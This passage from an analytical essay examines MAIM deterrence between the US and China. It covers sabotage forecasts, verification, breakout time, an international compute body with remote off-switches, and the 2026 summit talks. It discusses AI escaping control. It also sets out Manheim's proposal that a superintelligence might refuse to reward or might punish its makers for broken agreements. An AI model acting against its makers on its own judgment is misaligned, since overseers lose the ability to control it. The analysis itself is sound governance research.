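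Delaney's review offers a way to weigh this, starting with the forecast, which it puts at about 25 percent based on three credences. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to be disempowered, because its awareness of AI should grow, although its officials may find talk of total dominance hard to take seriously. Effective sabotage gets 60 percent because the strategic case for attacking is strong, but starting an attack is psychologically and institutionally difficult. The 60 percent for American acquiescence is based on how badly the United States would want to avoid a major war.

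Delaney describes the 25 percent result as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months, "and quite possibly much longer". But the second premise already requires a delay of at least six months, so the first two premises alone give a 42 percent chance that sabotage causes one. The 25 percent is the chance that sabotage causes this delay and the United States then backs down. The difference matters because the critics predict that racing will resume after a delay, whereas if the United States backs down, the delay could lead to a negotiated slowdown. Neither figure fully covers the case in which the United States expects sabotage and never races, even though deterrence would work best in that case.

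The estimates are also easy to change. The reader who calculated the falling cost of training gave 90, 95 and 70 percent for a campaign of low-level sabotage, or about 60 percent overall. Another reader thought Delaney's 70 percent was much too high, because confident technology executives could always assure China's leaders that the country was only slightly behind.

Delaney compares three outcomes to judge whether a slowdown would be good. In the first, sabotage escalates to nuclear war. In the second, the United States and China negotiate a long joint slowdown. That outcome's value is the chance of solving alignment with the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future the two countries share. In the third, China does not interfere and the United States races ahead. That outcome's value is the chance of solving alignment without the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future the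 United States dominates.

Leaving war aside, suppose that a long slowdown raises the chance of solving alignment from 40 to 60 percent. The slowdown is then worth having if a shared future is at least two-thirds as good as an American one (0.4 ÷ 0.6). If a six-month delay raises the chance only from 40 to 42 percent, the shared future must be at least 95 percent as good. Someone who strongly prefers American leadership could reasonably accept the long slowdown and reject the short one.

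A delay may improve safety less than its length suggests. *Against racing to AGI* describes the argument for racing that alignment research depends on having advanced models to study and to help with the work. If so, delaying the models also delays the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless expect a slowdown to give researchers more time to improve alignment techniques and society more time to prepare. They also worry that years of deterrence could make AI more dangerous. States in a standoff would want systems that police and outmanoeuvre their rivals, and training AI to do this might encourage it to seek power. It is uncertain how much MAIM would add to this risk, since states would train AI to favour their own interests anyway.

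The risk of war changes the comparison most when the delay is short. If pursuing the slowdown adds a 5 percent chance of nuclear war, and such a war is no worse than failing to solve alignment, the long slowdown is still worthwhile as long as the shared future is about 70 percent as good as the American one. The six-month delay is no longer worthwhile even if the two futures are equally good, because 95 percent of 42 is slightly less than 40. The calculation should include only the added risk, because a race to superintelligence could also start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not determine which course makes nuclear escalation more likely.

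## Ways out proposed from September 2025 to December 2026

Delaying a race is useful only if governments use the time, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the standoff itself will push them to. A state that fears sabotage, and fears an all-out race even more, has a reason to let rivals inspect its AI projects in return for inspecting theirs. Inspection makes limits on AI enforceable, because rivals can detect a violation and disable the project responsible. Enforceable limits can then replace much of the spying and sabotage that each state had been doing on its own. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states would hurry to build a verification system without this pressure.

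### What rivals can see

Until there are inspectors, the threat of sabotage depends on what intelligence services can find out. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can find out enough in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Arnold points out that chips, data centres and computing power are easy to count but may be poor guides to progress, which also comes from new algorithms, new architectures and ways of learning from less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Washington in January 2025 with a model that had cost considerably less to develop than its American counterparts. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for analysts to interpret, and from any of a dozen or more laboratories, some spread over several sites. Arnold also worries that spying to gauge a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its methods, so monitoring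 could itself raise tensions.

A government with poor intelligence can miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. Arnold imagines American officials noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. False alarms could easily outnumber true ones. If one large project in 50 is a real bid for superintelligence, 1,000 projects will include 20 real bids. An intelligence service that flags 95 percent of real bids and 5 percent of ordinary projects would flag 19 real bids and 49 ordinary projects, so only 28 percent of its alarms would be genuine. If inspectors could reduce the false alarms to one ordinary project in 200, about 80 percent of the alarms would be genuine.

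Arnold's objection is therefore also a good argument for inspection. But governments might not wait for inspection. A government that believes it must strike or be permanently subordinated will find it hard to wait for better information. Each side also has a reason to strike first, because it expects the other to strike on suspicion.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger. It gives less support to the first step of their argument, which needs a period in which the threat of sabotage is frightening enough to make rivals negotiate and accurate enough not to start a war.

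### Why a state would let inspectors in

In *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the security publication War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) presents the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban as a warning to anyone designing limits on AI. Early that year the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a seismologist; both were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each one was also an opportunity to spy. The negotiations for a complete ban failed, and the treaty that the powers signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

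Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. The agreement would give each country warning of the other's training runs but would not cap either's capabilities. Even so, its parts interfere with one another. More access gives more assurance but exposes more secrets, and restrictions that protect secrets leave doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more access. Better AI analysis helps inspectors catch violations but also lets them infer more from information they were not supposed to see.

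Daley adds that verification cannot create an interest in restraint where there is none. A state that expects a lasting monopoly from its lead has no reason to give its rivals warning. Hendrycks and Khoja can reply that the threat of sabotage is supposed to make the monopoly unattainable and so give the leader a reason to bargain. But the same threat makes inspection riskier, because a full declaration of a country's data centres is also a list of targets. A government that expects an attack may prefer to hide them. Deterrence could lead to openness or concealment, depending on which the government thinks will protect it better, and Hendrycks and Khoja rely on hiding being slow and expensive.

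Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten throttling to obtain a mutual agreement. Salib thus shares the view that pressure can produce agreement, but expects it to fail if the terms deny the weaker side a chance to catch up.

### From inspection to enforceable limits

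Inspection is supposed to solve a problem that US Vice President JD Vance described in an interview quoted in AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Asked whether the United States would pause frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact for this situation, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, that would not require the two countries to trust each other.

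Others expect China to cheat. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, contends that Beijing favours arms control on AI partly because American courts would make American companies obey the rules, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. This is a serious objection to any scheme that leaves each government to police its own laboratories, as Daley's partly does. It is weaker where foreign inspectors have access or where chips record how people use them. The paper also mentions that China is behind in foundation models, which would give it a reason to want limits even if it intended to comply with them.

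Detection also has to come in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* defines a country's "breakout time" as the time it needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level, and says the stability of a sabotage regime depends on rivals detecting and stopping the work faster than that. Suppose a rival needs six months to notice a secret project, three to be sure and reach a decision, and one to disable it. Those ten months are short enough if breakout takes a year, but far too long if AIs that can do research on their own have cut it to four months. Even immediate detection would then leave the rival no time to spare, because deciding and disabling the project would take all four months.

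The limits on infrastructure that the paper suggests to lengthen breakout time could go as far as dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Treaty of 1922. If AIs able to automate AI research already exist, however, that may not be enough, and countries might have to delete them and go back to weaker models. The paper concedes that the deletion would be difficult to verify, since models are much easier to copy than warships. Verification therefore gets harder the longer states wait. Inspectors who arrive before such models exist only have to watch for new ones, but those who arrive later must establish that no copy survives anywhere.

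According to the paper, the regime would also need laboratories secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but not rival states. No one has shown how to keep security at that level while AI improves both attack and defence.

### Whether agreement would replace sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja claim less about the last step than their argument seems to need. They write that verification measures could "supplement" unilateral espionage and sabotage as the basis of deterrence, but not that the measures would replace them. They also want the threat of disabling a project to back any agreement.

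An agreement that still relies on the threat of sabotage is not necessarily defective. Police also keep the power to use force after people have agreed on laws, and sabotaging a rival for breaking a rule that both states accepted is very different from sabotaging it out of nervousness. An agreement would give the parties a common standard for what counts as provocation. But the prohibition on superintelligence would continue unless the agreement included terms for lifting it.

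*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats the move from sabotage to agreement as an open research question, including what sort of frightening incident might prompt it and whether promises of non-aggression or shared benefits would help. The paper aims for what it calls an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere on demand. A sabotage regime with good monitoring and long breakout times would already resemble one. The paper favours using the Off Switch for a global halt until researchers have justified confidence that they can resume without risking catastrophe, which it acknowledges could take decades.

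Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, likewise propose to halt dangerous development until it can proceed without such risks, while people keep using current, safe AI. Both proposals come from MIRI, and both state a condition for ending the halt, but that condition concerns safety, not fear of a rival's dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* makes the converse point about MAIM, that even if the United States and China could somehow promise credibly never to seek dominance over each other, they might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it. A standoff that ended because the rivals had stopped fearing each other could therefore end too early.

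### An international body that controls the chips

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the most detailed attempt to extend MAIM into a permanent institution. States would set up an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, which would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips into a few monitored facilities and develop AI there. Its early government would be modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and their neighbours put coal and steel, two industries needed for war, under a common authority soon after fighting each other.

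The organisation would enforce its rules by cutting violators off, first from the most advanced models and, in the worst cases, from computing power in general. Separately, a large enough minority of member states (the author suggests about 30 percent as an illustration) could stop the work by triggering remote off-switches. As a last resort, any state with the means could bomb the facilities, which would be built far from cities for that reason. The author wants several ways to stop the work so that no group of states could shield a dangerous project and nobody who captured the organisation could use it to rule the others.

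This fills several gaps in the original plan. Rivals would have a place to conduct the research together and a rule for stopping it, and countries would regain control of more computing power as the situation settled, with quotas that reflected population and need. The minority rule also weakens the veto problem considerably. If ten states each have an independent 20 percent chance of objecting, they will all consent only 11 percent of the time, but if three must object to stop the work, it will go ahead 68 percent of the time. With 20 states and a threshold of six objectors, the figure is 80 percent. The rule helps only while objections are fairly rare. If each of the 20 states has a 40 percent chance of objecting, the work will go ahead about one time in eight under the same threshold.

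The right to bomb the facilities restores the single-state veto. Using it would be riskier than covert sabotage, since everybody would know who was responsible, and a state that had lost a vote might well accept the result instead of starting a war. But the author intends the power to be real and describes it as the ultimate check on the organisation. The strategy therefore provides much of what an endgame needs, without permanently removing the veto or specifying what evidence of safety would justify proceeding to superintelligence.

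Creating the institution looks harder than running it. The author hopes that France, Britain and other European states would start a coalition, strengthen their nuclear forces and warn others, including the United States, that developing AI beyond certain thresholds outside a common framework could provoke escalating intervention. The author guesses that France would probably not begin to apply such pressure until AIs had substantially automated AI research. The author expects several years between that point and any decisive military advantage, so there might still be time. But if the institution did not exist by then, the author's second-best option is a frontier AI project led by the United States and its democratic allies, with a pause at the threshold of automation. China and Russia could easily see that project as the kind of bid for dominance they are supposed to sabotage under MAIM.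 The author remains unsure whether the whole approach would do more good than harm.

### Restraint out of self-interest

Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 aim to make restraint depend less on sabotage. The legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly published theirs in the online journal Just Security. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that states can constrain frontier development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

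*The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that a moratorium serves a state's own interest under certain conditions, but leaves open whether those conditions hold now. It disputes the view that the race is always a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

To illustrate how the conditions might depend on MAIM's threat of sabotage, suppose that a state values mutual restraint at 10, a race between both sides at 3, racing alone at 12, and holding back while its rival races at 0. Racing is then better whatever the rival does (12 against 10, and 3 against 0). Now suppose that sabotage stops a lone racer half the time, and that when it does, both sides get 3. The average value of racing alone falls to 7.5, and that of holding back alone rises to 1.5. The state should now hold back if it thinks its rival is more than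 37.5 percent likely to do the same. If sabotage works only 30 percent of the time, that threshold rises to 75 percent, and if it works less than about 22 percent of the time, racing is again better whatever the rival does.

On these numbers, sabotage makes racing alone less attractive, and inspection gives each state confidence that its rival is holding back. As sabotage becomes less effective, inspection has to become more convincing, until no amount of it is enough. Without sabotage, restraint could last only if states came to value winning less, for instance because they became convinced that a superintelligence built in haste would escape its makers' control.

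If Martin and Kelly are right, a pause could last longer than critics of MAIM expect, but it would not be an ending. To move from a pause to a joint project, each state would have to value the project above the 10 it already has. If a state valued success at 30 and catastrophe at −100, it should agree once the risk of catastrophe fell below about 15 percent. That threshold is far higher than Compton's three in a million, and a government with different values would have a different one. Self-interest can explain why both states would pause, but they would still have to negotiate when to start the project.

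In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, David Manheim (2026) addresses what happens after someone has cheated. Because the winner of a race expects the system it builds to reward it, Manheim proposes that governments and companies agree publicly, well in advance, that anyone who breaks a widely endorsed agreement on AI ought to lose more than they gained by it. He argues that a future superintelligence with roughly human values would understand treachery, would probably have seen the agreement in its training data, and could refuse to reward its makers or could punish them.

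This deterrent would take effect once a finished superintelligence can defend itself and sabotage no longer works. It could matter even if the danger were uncertain. On the payoffs above, and with no sabotage, a one-in-six chance that the system would leave its makers with nothing is enough to make racing alone no better than mutual restraint. A government that valued winning at 100 would need to put that chance at 90 percent for racing alone to look no better than restraint.

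Whether the proposal deters a cheater depends on what kind of system the cheater expects to build. Manheim grants that a system might obey its makers and ignore broken promises, but calls building one disastrous and self-defeating because nobody could trust it. A state that wanted a strategic monopoly would probably disagree, since it would be trying to build an obedient system, and it could try to train the model to disregard the agreement. Manheim says the proposal is not sufficient for safety and hopes only to shift incentives at the margin. The proposal would also help to enforce an endgame but does not supply one, because a superintelligence could punish unsanctioned development only if states had first decided what development was sanctioned.

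### The US–China talks of 2026

Hendrycks and his co-authors made their supervised recursion conditional on détente, shared supervision, a low tolerance for risk and negotiated sharing of the benefits. The United States and China moved some way towards détente in 2026. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, their governments had been easing tensions for about six months, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Washington had relaxed some controls on AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, while keeping strict controls on the best chips, and Beijing had suspended its export controls on rare earths until November. The leaders also agreed on "strategic stability", although, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out, they define it differently.

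AI became a main subject before Xi's visit to the White House in September. Official talks on AI safety had stopped for two years. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) welcomed their return but warned against expecting a grand bargain. She wanted each side to learn enough about the other's fears to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had already warned that safety talks might be another attempt to contain the country. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, noted that China had not yet said publicly what it wanted from the talks.

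After the September summit, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* had listed emergency communication among the ways to keep a sabotage regime from escalating. Such a channel could prevent a war over a malfunction that one side mistook for an attack. It gives neither country access to the other's laboratories, so it falls well short of shared supervision.

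Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's December column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) did not find that agreement in any of the written statements released after the talks. Even if it were put in writing, the agreement would cover how armed forces use AI, and either country could still begin a recursion.

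The leaders also did not announce a level of risk that both would accept or a plan for dividing the gains from superintelligence. Sales of Nvidia chips give China some of the benefits of AI, but China depends on a supplier that could stop selling.

The talks do not count as a success for MAIM. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says that concern about catastrophic risks to humanity put AI at the top of the September agenda. Around the time of the May summit, Bessent said instead that China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead. If Bessent was right, the talks depend on an American lead, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja expect cooperation to come from each side's ability to stop the other.
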